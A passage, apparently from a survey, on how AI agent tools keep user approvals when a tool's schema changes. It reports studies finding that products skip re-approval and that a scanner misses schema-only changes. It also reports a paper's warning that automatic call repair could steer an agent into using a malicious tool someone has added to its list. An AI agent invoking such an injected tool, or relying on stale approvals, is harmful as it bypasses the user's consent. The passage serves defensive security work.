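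Current software does less than any of these rules require. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six asked for approval again when a tool's schema changed to accept more inputs. In the code editor VS Code, approvals remain valid as long as the tool keeps its name. The security scanner mcp-scan compared only descriptions, so it gave no warning when the schema alone changed.

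Bharti found that checking only the servers that have changed before is not enough either, because it misses many changed descriptions in the registry. Bharti recommends tying each check to the exact text examined and rechecking all servers at regular intervals.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* warns that automatic repair, which fixes harmless failures, could also hide an attack in which someone adds a malicious tool to the list. If an agent calls that tool with a missing field, the call would normally fail, and a developer might investigate. SchemaShield-Lite would help the model complete the call. When a call names no tool, the model chooses again from everything on the list, including the malicious tool. The paper therefore advises developers to check where newly added tools come from before allowing automatic repair.
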